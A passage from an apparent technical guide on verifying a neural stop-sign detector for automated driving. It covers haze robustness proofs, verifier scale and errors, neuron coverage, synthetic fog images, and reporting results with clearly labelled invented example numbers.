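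DeepCert also models changes in contrast, and it models blur by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Paterson, Wu and colleagues' formal encoding covers haze, but they evaluated blur and contrast only by testing.

Testing is faster, but it can miss failures. DeepCert's test mode runs a binary search between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, to narrow down the haze strength at which the classifier begins to fail. This works if the classifier fails at every strength above that point. For 30 traffic-sign images, the tests and the proofs gave the same limits.

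For an image of a truck from a different data set, CIFAR-10, the test mode put the limit at 0.365, but the verifier found an error at 0.0723. The classifier mistook the truck for a car at strengths of 0.0723, 0.1 and 0.15, labelled it correctly at 0.18, 0.2 and 0.25, and failed again at 0.365. The search never tried a value below 0.25 because the label was correct there, so the tested limit was five times too high. Testing in small, regular steps would have caught this error, but it could still miss one that spans a narrower range of strengths.

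Paterson, Wu and colleagues ran the proofs only on their simplest models. The two traffic-sign models they verified had accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7% on ordinary test images without haze. They tested the better models, which had accuracies above 98%, but did not formally verify them.

A robust label can also be a sign of a fault. Both of the more accurate models were almost unaffected by haze for one speed-limit class because they assigned that class to a blank image of solid fog. A stop-sign detector that reported a stop sign in any thick fog would pass every haze proof on images of stop signs but violate SR2, the limit on false reports. The team therefore has to run the same proofs on images without a stop sign.

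### The fog plot for the stop-sign detector

In the AMLAS example, Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert to find the fog level at which the detector stops meeting its requirements. Their plot shows mean average precision falling as the fog thickens, until it violates requirement MLR1 at strengths above 0.5. The plot is illustrative, so 0.5 is not a measured result. They argue that if fog never exceeds this strength in normal operation, the detector meets its robustness requirement.

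To make that argument, the team has to express 0.5 in terms that a weather station can measure. Haze of strength $\epsilon$ leaves a share $1-\epsilon$ of the contrast. Under the approximation used earlier to divide fog into classes, a sign at distance $d$ keeps a share $e^{-3d/V}$ when the visibility is $V$, so

$$V = \frac{3d}{-\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

A strength of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, and about 87 metres for a sign 20 metres away. Since SR1 applies at up to 80 metres, the team could claim compliance only down to a visibility of about 350 metres, and many fogs are thicker than that. The formula also applies the same haze to the whole image, whereas real fog with a visibility of about 350 metres would reduce the contrast of the road ten metres ahead by only about 8%.

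The plot also shows a different quantity from the one DeepCert proves. It shows mean average precision, a score for the whole set that can stay above 0.90 after the detector has begun to miss signs. Paterson and colleagues describe the proof as ruling out misclassification of any sample in the verification set below a given strength. For model 1B in the table above, the guarantee for all six images ends at a strength of 0.225, although five of the six labels are still correct at 0.5. The team should therefore plot the share of images for which the proof succeeds at each strength, next to the average precision from tests.

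A completed set of proofs would establish that the classifier labels each chosen image correctly under uniform haze of the chosen colour, at every strength up to $p$. It would not establish anything about other images. To extend the claim to other signs, the team can count each image as one trial. 59 successful proofs for independently chosen signs then count the same as 59 passed tests, because each proof covers the range of haze strengths but leaves uncertain which signs the car will meet.

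DeepCert's proofs also cover only the label given to a sign, but the detector must first find the sign in the image. Paterson and colleagues propose a separate method for proving that small changes to the input do not cause missed detections.

### Proofs over whole operating regions

Proofs are much more useful when a network has a few inputs with physical meanings. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can write a property for a region of these inputs, such as every encounter within certain ranges of distance and speed. That region is an operating condition, and a proof covers every point in it. By contrast, a VerticalCAS cell counted as covered if it contained a single data point.

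Ladner and colleagues report results for ten properties of these networks. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 cases. Early verification took between seconds and days per case, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

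This approach does not transfer directly to the stop-sign detector, because nobody can describe "all images of a stop sign in heavy rain" as a set of ranges for pixel values. Researchers have tried two ways around this problem.

One approach is to build the region from data. In a benchmark called safeNLP, researchers took sentences that a chatbot might receive, generated variants with the same meaning, converted each variant into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. They then tested whether a small network gives every point in the box the same label. The best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and refuted it for 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample does not always reveal a failure that a user could cause. A box around a group of foggy images would have the same weakness.

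The other is to attach a second network that generates the image from a few numbers. In a benchmark for steering an aircraft along a taxiway, two inputs describe the aircraft's position and heading, and two others represent changes in the environment. The verifier treats the image generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs. The tools reached a result for all 60 properties, proving that the output stays within the expected range for 59 of them. For the stop-sign detector, such inputs could include distance and fog density. The proof would cover only images the generator can produce, so the team would need evidence that these resemble images from the car's camera.

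### How large a network verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition is the latest comparison of verifiers on equal terms. The table shows the best tool's results on five of the competition's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, small camera movements | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
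| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verifiers can therefore settle many but not all questions about image classifiers with a few million parameters. The proportions settled in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks are not typical of ordinary images, because the organisers left out cases that a basic method could prove easily.

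Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether the tools can settle a case. In another benchmark, they settled all 32 cases on networks with up to 67 million parameters, but those networks have only two inputs and many of their parameters are zero. The size of the permitted change also matters. The indoor benchmark models real camera movements, which resemble an operating condition, but its example movement is only a hundredth of a millimetre.

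The traffic-sign benchmark is the closest to the stop-sign example and has the worst results. It tests nine images with five limits on how much each pixel can change (1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels), which gives 45 cases. No tool proved any of them. The best tool found counterexamples in 36, so in most cases the problem was the classifier rather than the verifier. These networks restrict most of their parameters to two values to save memory, so the result may not apply to other designs.

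Object detectors are even harder to verify formally. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used type of detector. The competition includes a simplified version that replaces the main part of the original with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one box identifies the same object with enough confidence. As described, the property does not limit the box's position, so even a successful proof would not support SR3, the limit on position errors. Paterson and colleagues conclude that proof techniques do not yet scale to many networks used in industry.

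Developers can make proofs easier by training the network for robustness, but this usually lowers accuracy. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. For a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps, Ladner and colleagues report 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy. For a network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Eight steps are about 3% of the brightness range, far less than the change caused by moderate fog. A detector trained this way might no longer meet MLR1 in clear weather.

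### Errors in the verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. On the main benchmarks of the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had used an AI coding tool to write it in two months. Not all of these errors are false proofs. Agate had 955 errors, and its developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

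A result labelled "verified" may also rest on evidence weaker than a proof. The tool SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong even when the program works as intended. Another tool, NNV, includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The verification log should therefore name the method and settings as well as the tool.

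Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the car's computer rounds every result. An image very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore pass in the proof and fail on the road. The competition's organisers had to put counterexamples that depended on output differences of up to 0.0001 in a separate category. The differences are larger for the stop-sign detector because the car runs a lower-precision version of it, so the team should verify that version rather than the original.

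Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a proof is harder. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, the team can run two verifiers that use different methods and investigate any disagreement.

### How neuron coverage works

Neuron coverage adapts code coverage, a measure from conventional software testing, to neural networks. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. It is useful because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. Wiesbrock traces neuron coverage to Pei and colleagues, who introduced it in a testing system called DeepXplore.

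To calculate it, the team runs every test image through the network and records which neurons are active. In the simplest version, which *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes for ReLU neurons, a neuron is active if its output is positive. A neuron counts as covered once any image has activated it. With $N$ as the set of neurons, $T$ as the set of test images and $a_n(x)$ as the output of neuron $n$ for image $x$, the coverage is

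$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : a_n(x) > 0 \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

If a network has 10,000 neurons and the test images activate 9,200 of them at least once, neuron coverage is 92%. To measure this, the team needs access to the network's internal activations but does not need labels for the images.

The analogy with code has an important weakness because a neuron has no specification. A statement in a program usually carries out a rule that someone wrote, so a tester can say what it should do. Activating a neuron once also reveals little about what happens at other values. For example, if the toy network from the section on proofs had a margin of $0.8 - \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, tests at $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$ would both pass with a margin of 0.3. Together they would activate both neurons, so coverage would be 100%, but at $x = 0.9$ the margin would be −0.1 and the network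 would be wrong. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports the same problem in practice, with failures in unusual cases that appeared only after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

Researchers have proposed stricter versions of neuron coverage. One divides the range of values that each neuron had during training into sections and requires the tests to reach every section. Another requires tests that push neurons beyond that range. A third adapts modified condition/decision coverage, a strict criterion for conventional software that requires tests to show that each condition independently affects a decision. The adapted version covers the effects of neurons in one layer on those in the next. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes criteria of this third kind and shows that they are stricter than simple neuron coverage, but a stricter criterion is not necessarily better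 at finding faults.

### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

A useful coverage measure should be higher for test sets that reveal more problems. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluated several such measures and found that many were not sensitive to how varied a test set was or how well it detected defects. The researchers planned to develop measures based on patterns of active neurons, which they hoped would be more meaningful.

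*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) is more pessimistic. It cites preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between coverage measures and either a model's performance or its robustness to deliberate attacks. This is weaker evidence against coverage measures than it may appear, because a good test set can expose a bad model, so a measure of how thorough the tests are need not be higher for better models.

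The same paper makes a stronger objection that would also apply to better measures. High neuron coverage shows that the tests activate features the model learned in training. If the training images contained no snow, the network may have no neurons for snow, and a test set without snow could still activate every neuron. The measure is therefore least informative about conditions missing from both data sets, which are among the most important for a safety case. Measuring coverage of operating conditions avoids this weakness if someone has listed snow as a condition.

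In his 2026 report, Wiesbrock accepts that neuron coverage tests check a network's structure and can point to systematic errors, but objects that they do not establish whether the results are valid for the intended use. The coverage figure does not measure how often the active neurons led to a correct output, or how often the tested conditions occur on the road.

The team can check neuron coverage on its own detector by drawing many test sets from its labelled images, some with fog and some without, and comparing each set's neuron coverage with the number of different failure conditions it reveals. The sets need to be the same size because larger sets tend to activate more neurons and find more failures. If sets without fog score as highly as sets with fog, neuron coverage cannot show whether the tests include fog.

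Neuron coverage can help find missing verification data even if it is a poor overall measure. If some neurons are active for many training images but no verification images, the team can look at the training images that activate those neurons most strongly. If these images share a condition that the verification data lack, the team can add examples of it to the verification data and, if necessary, add the condition to the ODD.

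### Using the results in the safety case

Each result supports a narrow claim, and the argument has to supply the rest.

| Result | Claim it can support | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof against small pixel changes | The labels of the chosen images survive sensor noise within the limit | Measurements showing that the camera's noise stays within the limit |
| Proof against uniform haze | The labels of the chosen images stay correct up to the stated strength | Evidence that real fog has a similar effect, and enough images |
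| Proof over a region of physical inputs | The network has the stated property throughout the region | Evidence that the property is enough for safety and that the inputs are accurate |
| Counterexample | The network lacks the stated property | A judgement on whether the input can occur in use |
| Neuron coverage | The tests activated the stated share of neurons | Separate evidence about operating conditions and performance |

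The proof of robustness to pixel changes fits EASA's requirement that a model be stable, but citing it for MLR2 would be misleading, because MLR2 concerns weather, light and the state of the sign. A haze proof can support the fog part of MLR2 if the team also justifies, as AMLAS requires, treating uniform haze as a sufficient representation of fog. It does not cover rain or glare, which would each need to be modelled separately.

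Neuron coverage belongs in the verification log, as a record of how the team looked for gaps in the tests. It should not appear as support for G5.9, the claim that the test data are sufficient, because a reviewer could not tell from a figure of 92% whether the tests included any foggy images.

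## Simulated and altered images as evidence for rare conditions

A severely damaged sign in heavy fog at night may be so rare that the verification team never records one. AMLAS lets the team fill such gaps with artificial images. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues have too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. If no real photographs of an obscured sign in fog and low light are available, they propose altering existing photographs to show those conditions. Hawkins and colleagues expect the team to justify why the artificial conditions are realistic enough, and to provide evidence that any differences between simulation and reality do not matter for safety.

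### Simulators, altered photographs and generated images

A driving simulator such as CARLA builds the road, the sign and the weather from 3D models and calculates what a camera would see. The labels are exact, and unlike with recorded images, the car's braking can change the next frame. The whole safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, rests on a simulator. But simulated scenes differ from real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists differences in object appearance, environmental conditions, sensor characteristics, background complexity and scene composition.

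A team can use a formula to add fog or rain to a photograph. The altered image still shows a real street and sign through a real camera, and its labels usually stay valid. It lacks whatever the formula omits, such as water on the windscreen, the glow around headlights, or the longer exposure that a camera uses in dim light. To add realistic fog, software may also have to estimate the distance to each object from the image. All altered versions of one photograph show the same sign, even if the team makes a thousand of them.

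A generative model learns what fog or snow looks like from example images, so nobody has to write down the physics. Its images can be very realistic, but the model may also bend the road, change the lettering on a sign or remove the sign.

### From DeepRoad to diffusion models

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained the GAN on sunny driving footage and on 1,000 YouTube frames each of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to turn the sunny frames into snowy and rainy ones. They ran three steering models on both versions and found thousands of inconsistencies, which they defined as cases where a model's steering angles for the two versions differed by more than a set limit.

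This kind of test doesn't need the correct answer. It only assumes that the weather should barely change the steering, so a model that makes the same mistake in both versions of a scene passes. Hawkins and colleagues ask for more from DeepRoad evidence, including the correct label for each scene. Zhang and colleagues also judged the realism of the images only by eye, so an inconsistency could come from a poor image rather than a poor model. They had raised the same problem with an earlier tool, DeepTest, which imitated rain by drawing lines across the picture.

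Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, often guided by a written description. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies, 41 of which generate or modify content to make simulated tests more realistic. Fourteen of these use diffusion models, twelve use GANs, and six use neural rendering, which rebuilds a recorded scene to show it from new positions.

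In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to change the weather and surroundings in a driving simulator. Depending on the method, 52% to 99% of the generated images were valid. The best method, inpainting, keeps the pixels of the road and repaints everything else. In 108 simulations, the new images exposed 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions. The tests changed only the images the systems received, so adding snow did not make the road more slippery.

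Inpainting would be a poor way to test the stop-sign detector in fog. If the team protected the sign's pixels, the label would stay correct, but the sign would look sharp and bright against a foggy background. The test would then omit the main difficulty, which is detecting a sign through fog.

*BodyBridge* (2026) translates simulated pedestrians and other vulnerable road users into realistic images. Its detector results show how much these images help in training, but not whether they make a valid test.

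### Labels, cameras and independence

Every altered or generated image needs a check that its label is still correct. Baresi and colleagues automated this by comparing the outline of the road before and after the change and discarding images in which it had shifted too much. They report a false-positive rate as low as 3%. For the detector, the team would compare the position and lettering of the sign instead. If 3% of the generated images had lost their sign, the test would wrongly count 3% of signs as missed, which is more than half of the 5% that SR1 permits. A person should therefore also examine a random sample of the images.

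The opposite mistake is to discard an image because the sign has become hard to see. The sign is still there, so if the ODD includes fog that dense, missing it counts as a detector failure.

To support AMLAS's claim that the test platform represents the operational one, the images also have to resemble those from the car's own camera. Paterson and colleagues accept images from a different camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. A simulated camera needs at least as much justification. Images fed into the software after the camera bypass its exposure control, so the team should test that control separately. Some simulators give different results when they repeat the same test, which makes single runs unreliable. Hawkins and colleagues advise recording the simulator's configuration and note that the simulator may need its own assurance process.

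Synthetic test data can easily lose its independence from the training data. If the developers train the detector on artificial rain and the verification team makes its test images with the same software, the detector may do well because it has learned that software's version of rain. The verification team should use different software and record in the verification log which software the developers used.

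### A paired comparison with invented numbers

Before relying on synthetic fog, the team can test whether it affects the detector as real fog does. The team photographs 400 signs from the same positions on clear days and in real fog, measuring the visibility each time. It then adds synthetic fog of the same density as the real fog to the clear photographs. The positions have to match closely because misaligned pairs make the difference between real and synthetic images look larger than it is, as *C-DFF* (2026) warns for a related kind of comparison.

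All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Found in real fog | Missed in real fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in synthetic fog | 364 | 16 | 380 |
| Missed in synthetic fog | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 370 | 30 | 400 |

The detector misses 5% of the signs in synthetic fog and 7.5% in real fog. Its results disagree for 22 pairs, or 5.5%. The 16 signs that it found in synthetic fog but missed in real fog matter most, because a synthetic test would have hidden those failures. If $R$ is the miss rate in real fog, $S$ the miss rate in synthetic fog and $D$ the share of pairs with a hidden failure, then

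$$R \le S + D.$$

The team therefore has to add $D$ to a synthetic result as an allowance. Here $D$ is 4%, but with only 400 pairs the true value could be as high as 6.4%.

Suppose the team makes 300 synthetic images of severely damaged signs in high fog in the dark, a cell for which it has no real images, and the detector misses three. The observed miss rate on synthetic images is 1%, with an upper limit of 2.9%. Adding the allowance raises the upper limit to 9.3% for real images. Each of the two limits added has 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The team can therefore claim that the detector finds at least 90.7% of such signs, which falls short of the 95% that SR1 requires.

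The team needs better synthetic fog. More synthetic images would not help, because the allowance alone exceeds the permitted 5%. If only four of the 400 pairs had a hidden failure, the allowance would be about 2.5%, and roughly 150 synthetic images without a miss would support the 95% claim.

The calculation assumes that hidden failures are no more common in the new cell than in the paired images. Darkness and damage could easily make them more common. For instance, headlights light up real fog in a way the formula leaves out. The pairs should therefore include some dark scenes and some damaged signs.

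### How large the gaps are in practice

The most relevant measurements come from semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took models trained on ordinary street scenes and tested them on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, and on clear photographs with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption added. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed across models.

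| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions, averaged | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, but the results for separate conditions give much weaker support. The correlation for fog was 0.349, so scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so an effect's name is a poor guide to what it tests.

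Even a high correlation would be weak support for MLR2. If every model scored 20 points higher in synthetic snow than in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect. A high correlation would help developers choose the better of two models, but a safety case has to show that one particular model scores at least 0.90. A paired comparison directly measures the difference between synthetic and real scores. These results also cover only one set of simple image filters, and a more carefully built fog model might do better.

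In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion generators to make synthetic counterparts of real street images and compared three fixed models' outputs on 96 closely matched pairs. The drivable areas that a model marked in the real and synthetic images overlapped by only 0.38 to 0.58 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The generator with the best overlap was one of three that the researchers had classed as visual failures, so agreement between outputs is not enough to show that the images are realistic.

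They also compared which parts of each image the output depended on. To find these, they searched for a small change to the image that would shift the output by a set amount. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons, the synthetic image looked faithful and gave a similar output, but the model relied on noticeably different parts of it. For example, a stop-sign detector might pass a test in synthetic fog by relying on a sharp edge that the software leaves around the signs, and then fail in real fog.

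The figure of 426 depends on rankings within this small benchmark, which covers only three road scenes, so it is not a general rate. Two ways of identifying the decisive parts also ranked the generators inconsistently for two of the three models. Safaei and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. It is most useful for explaining why a synthetic test went well.

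Other studies measure the gap by training models on synthetic data and testing them on real data. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) finds that detectors trained on synthetic fog did slightly worse in real fog than a detector trained only on clear weather. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) reports that detectors trained only on simulated data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness, performed poorly on real data. For vehicles that share sensor data, *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites a drop of up to 40% in average precision when a model moved from simulated to real data. These results show that models are sensitive to the difference, but they do not supply the allowance for a test, because the stop-sign detector is in the reverse situation: it is trained mostly on real images and tested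 on synthetic ones during verification.

Lambertenghi and colleagues found direct or matched comparisons with reality in 132 of their 235 studies. They distinguish false confidence, when a simulated test misses failures that occur in reality, from false alarms, when it produces failures that do not. The 600 failures in the lane-keeping study could include false alarms, so a team should treat such failures as unconfirmed and try to reproduce them with real images.

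### Filling a coverage table with synthetic images

Synthetic images make a coverage table very easy to fill. A team could take 100 clear photographs of stop signs and use software to render each in all 1,728 combinations of conditions. The resulting 172,800 images would give full coverage, with 100 in every cell. But they would still show only 100 signs, and every foggy cell would depend on the same fog formula, so an error in that formula would affect all of those cells.

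The problem is worst in the rarest cells. A generative model has probably seen few examples of a damaged sign in fog at night, so it has to combine features it learned separately. The team also has no real images to check the result against, which is why it used synthetic ones. Filling the cell with these unchecked images hides the lack of evidence from a reviewer, who would have noticed an empty cell.

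Synthetic images can reveal real weaknesses, and some cells may have no other evidence, so refusing them all would go too far. The team can avoid most of the danger by counting real and synthetic images separately. Suppose 600 of the 1,728 cells contain real images and another 900 contain only synthetic ones. A combined coverage figure of 87% would hide that real images cover only 35%. Results should also be reported separately, as in these three invented cells without rain, glare or obscuration.

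| Cell | Real images (misses) | Synthetic images (misses) | What the team can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fog, normal light, no damage | 200 (2) | 0 | The detector meets the 95% target |
| High fog, normal light, no damage | 60 (4) | 300 (6) | The target is not shown |
| High fog, dark, severe damage | 0 | 300 (3) | At least 91%, if the fog allowance applies here |

In the second row, pooling the images would give 10 misses in 360, or 2.8%, and the cell would appear to pass. The miss rate on the real images alone is 6.7%. Where the two rates lead to different results, the rate from the real images should be used.

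The team should also collect real images for some of the cells it has filled synthetically, after predicting the results from the synthetic images and the allowance. If the predictions fail, the allowance is too small and the team has to withdraw the claims that depend on it. Choosing these cells at random prevents the team from checking only the easy ones. Some rare combinations are easier to stage than to find. MLR2 has nine combinations of obscuration and damage, so a team that takes nine prepared signs to a foggy road at night can obtain real images for nine cells in one trip.

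For cells that still have only synthetic images, the safety case should identify the generator, the allowance and the real cells that support the allowance. If no real cell is similar enough to support one, the team can report how the detector performed on the synthetic images but cannot claim a success rate on the road. The team must then exclude that combination of conditions from the ODD or show that the rest of the car keeps the risk acceptable when the detector misses the sign.

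## Presenting the results to a safety engineer

The safety engineer responsible for the whole car probably did not train the stop-sign detector and may never look at its test images. This engineer has to determine from the verification report whether the detector meets each requirement, where it fails, how certain the findings are, and how the rest of the car must handle the failures. AMLAS only recommends reporting the results in terms that are meaningful to such a reader, so the verification team chooses the layout.

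A workable report starts with a table that traces each requirement to its tests and proofs. Next come the results for single conditions, a grid of results for pairs of conditions, a list of gaps, the assumptions, and a log of how the team handled the data. The example below shows these parts for the stop-sign detector. All its numbers are invented, including those for the car.

### Tracing requirements to evidence

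*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) has one table that lists all 34 documents AMLAS calls for, the stages that use or produce each one, and where to find it. An assessor can use it to locate the verification log quickly. The safety engineer also needs the verification outcome, so the specimen adds it.

| Requirement | Evidence | Result (invented) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
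| MLR1: mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 | Test T1: 1,200 approaches | 0.93, lower limit 0.92 | Met |
| MLR2: the same in all listed conditions | T1, grouped by condition and by pair; proof P1: 59 sign images in uniform haze | One pair failed, one untested, six undecided; P1 succeeded for all 59 images | Not met |
| SR1: sign found in 95% of frames within 80 m | T1 | 97.1%, lower limit 96.7% | Met on average, not in every pair |
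| SR2: false reports in under 1% of frames | Test T2: 300 drives | 0.4%, upper limit 0.6% | Met |
| SR3: position within 1.2 m | Test T3: 200 surveyed signs | Largest error 1.1 m | Met for these signs |

Each of the 1,200 approaches is to a different sign. The limits are at 95% confidence, and the team calculates those for T1 by resampling whole approaches.

MLR2 must hold over all the listed conditions, so one failed pair is enough to fail it. The proof does not change that, because P1 applies only to haze up to a strength of 0.2 (a visibility of about 1,100 metres for a sign 80 metres away) and only to the label of a sign that the detector has already found.

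### Results for single conditions

The second table gives the number of approaches each score is based on and defines the conditions in measurable units. The last column shows how many signs the car recognised too late for a gentle stop.

| Condition | Approaches | Frames with sign found | Lower limit | Late signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog (visibility over 1,000 m) | 330 | 97.8% | 97.1% | 0 |
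| Low fog (350 to 1,000 m) | 300 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 0 |
| Medium fog (170 to 350 m) | 290 | 97.0% | 96.2% | 0 |
| High fog (100 to 170 m) | 280 | 95.9% | 95.1% | 4 |
| Dark (sun below the horizon) | 365 | 96.1% | 95.4% | 4 |

These extracts are invented. The full table would have a row for each of the 21 conditions in MLR2 and would include the mAP, because MLR2 uses that score. It would also count real and synthetic images separately, whereas the specimen includes only real images.

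Every row is above the 95% in SR1, so a reader who stopped here would conclude that the detector copes with fog and with darkness. Only the last column gives a reason to doubt this.

### The grid of pairs

The grid needs a fixed rule for each mark, chosen before the tests:

- Passed: the lower limit is at least 95%.
- Failed: the measured share is below 95%.
- Undecided: the measured share is at least 95%, but the lower limit is not.
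- Untested: the pair can occur, but the team has no approaches with it.
- Excluded: the pair cannot occur under the stated definitions.

Each entry below gives the share of frames in which the sign was found, the lower limit in brackets, and the number of approaches. The numbers are invented.

| | Normal light | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fog | Passed: 97.8% (96.5%), 105 | Passed: 97.6% (96.2%), 95 | Passed: 97.0% (95.7%), 100 |
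| High fog | Passed: 97.2% (96.0%), 115 | Passed: 96.8% (95.5%), 105 | **Failed**: 92.0% (89.0%), 60 |
| Sun glare at 0 degrees | Undecided: 96.1% (94.4%), 60 | Passed: 96.6% (95.5%), 140 | **Excluded** |
| Severe damage | Passed: 97.0% (95.9%), 150 | **Untested**: 0 | Passed: 96.5% (95.2%), 110 |

The detector passes in high fog when the light is normal or bright, and in darkness when fog is low. It fails when high fog and darkness occur together. The 60 approaches with both conditions were too few to bring either the score for high fog or the score for darkness below 95%.

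The complete grid has 183 pairs. In the specimen, 172 passed, one failed, six are undecided and one is untested. The other three are excluded because sun glare, at any of the three angles, cannot occur after sunset. The 95% confidence applies to each limit separately, so a few weak pairs could have passed by chance.

"Excluded" is the easiest mark to misuse. After a failure, the manufacturer may decide that the car will not drive in high fog at night. The car can still meet that pair of conditions on the road and has to recognise it and respond, so the pair needs a separate mark, such as "outside the ODD". Marking it "excluded" would remove the failure from the grid and hide the car's need for a fog sensor.

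### Gaps, assumptions and the data log

Each gap needs a reason, an action and a rule for what happens in the meantime. In a real report it also needs a named person and a date.

| Gap (invented) | Reason | Action | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fog, dark: failed | Four of 60 signs recognised late, three of them with oncoming headlights | Record more approaches with and without headlights, then retrain | The car does not drive in this pair |
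| Severe damage, bright: untested | The crew recorded damaged signs only on overcast days and at night | Record 100 approaches in bright light | Treat as failed |
| Six undecided pairs | Too few approaches | Fix the new sample size, then record new approaches | Make no claim for these pairs |
| Headlamp glare: not in MLR2 | The glare dimension covers only the sun | Add a dimension and relabel the dark images | Limit claims about darkness to traffic like that in the recordings |

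The three exclusions belong next to this list, with their evidence. In the specimen, the team defines darkness by the sun's position and has found no image from its recorded drives labelled with both darkness and sun glare.

The safety engineer can tell from the assumptions when the results stop applying. The specimen assumes a speed of at most 30 miles an hour, 30 frames a second, a particular camera behind a clean windscreen, and a decision component that accepts a sign when the detector finds it in at least three of five consecutive frames. AMLAS already has a place for most of these assumptions. The 2025 account by Paterson and colleagues includes a deployment assumptions log, which covers the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs expected in use.

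An assumption is more useful if the car can check that it holds. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector intended only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver if it gets too dark. The stop-sign car would need similar checks for speed and for dirt on the windscreen.

The data log shows who could have influenced the score. In the specimen, another company recorded all 1,226 approaches in towns that the developers had not used. The developers received the names of the failed conditions but no images. The team discarded 26 approaches that were recorded with a faulty camera before anyone ran the detector. The timing matters because a team that discards images after seeing the results can remove the failures.

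### Rewriting a poor claim

The detector found the sign in 97.1% of frames, and the test set covers all 21 single conditions, 179 of the 180 pairs that can occur and, say, 610 of the 1,296 full combinations (47%). Summarising these results as "97% accuracy, 100% coverage" could mislead. "Accuracy" has no fixed meaning for an object detector, and the average depends on the mix of conditions in the test set. The coverage figure is true only of single conditions, which the summary doesn't mention.

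A claim that the team could defend is longer:

> In 1,200 approaches to different signs, model 4.2 found the stop sign in 97.1% of frames within 80 metres (at least 96.7%, with 95% confidence). It met the 95% limit in 172 of the 180 pairs of conditions that can occur. It failed in high fog after dark. Six pairs are undecided, and severe damage in bright light is untested. The results apply to the listed camera and to speeds up to 30 miles an hour.

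A reviewer can check every part of this against the tables, and a safety engineer can see at once which conditions need attention.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

The detector missed 8% of frames in high fog after dark. To find out what that does to the car, the team first needs the distance at which the car must have recognised the sign. With speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

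$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

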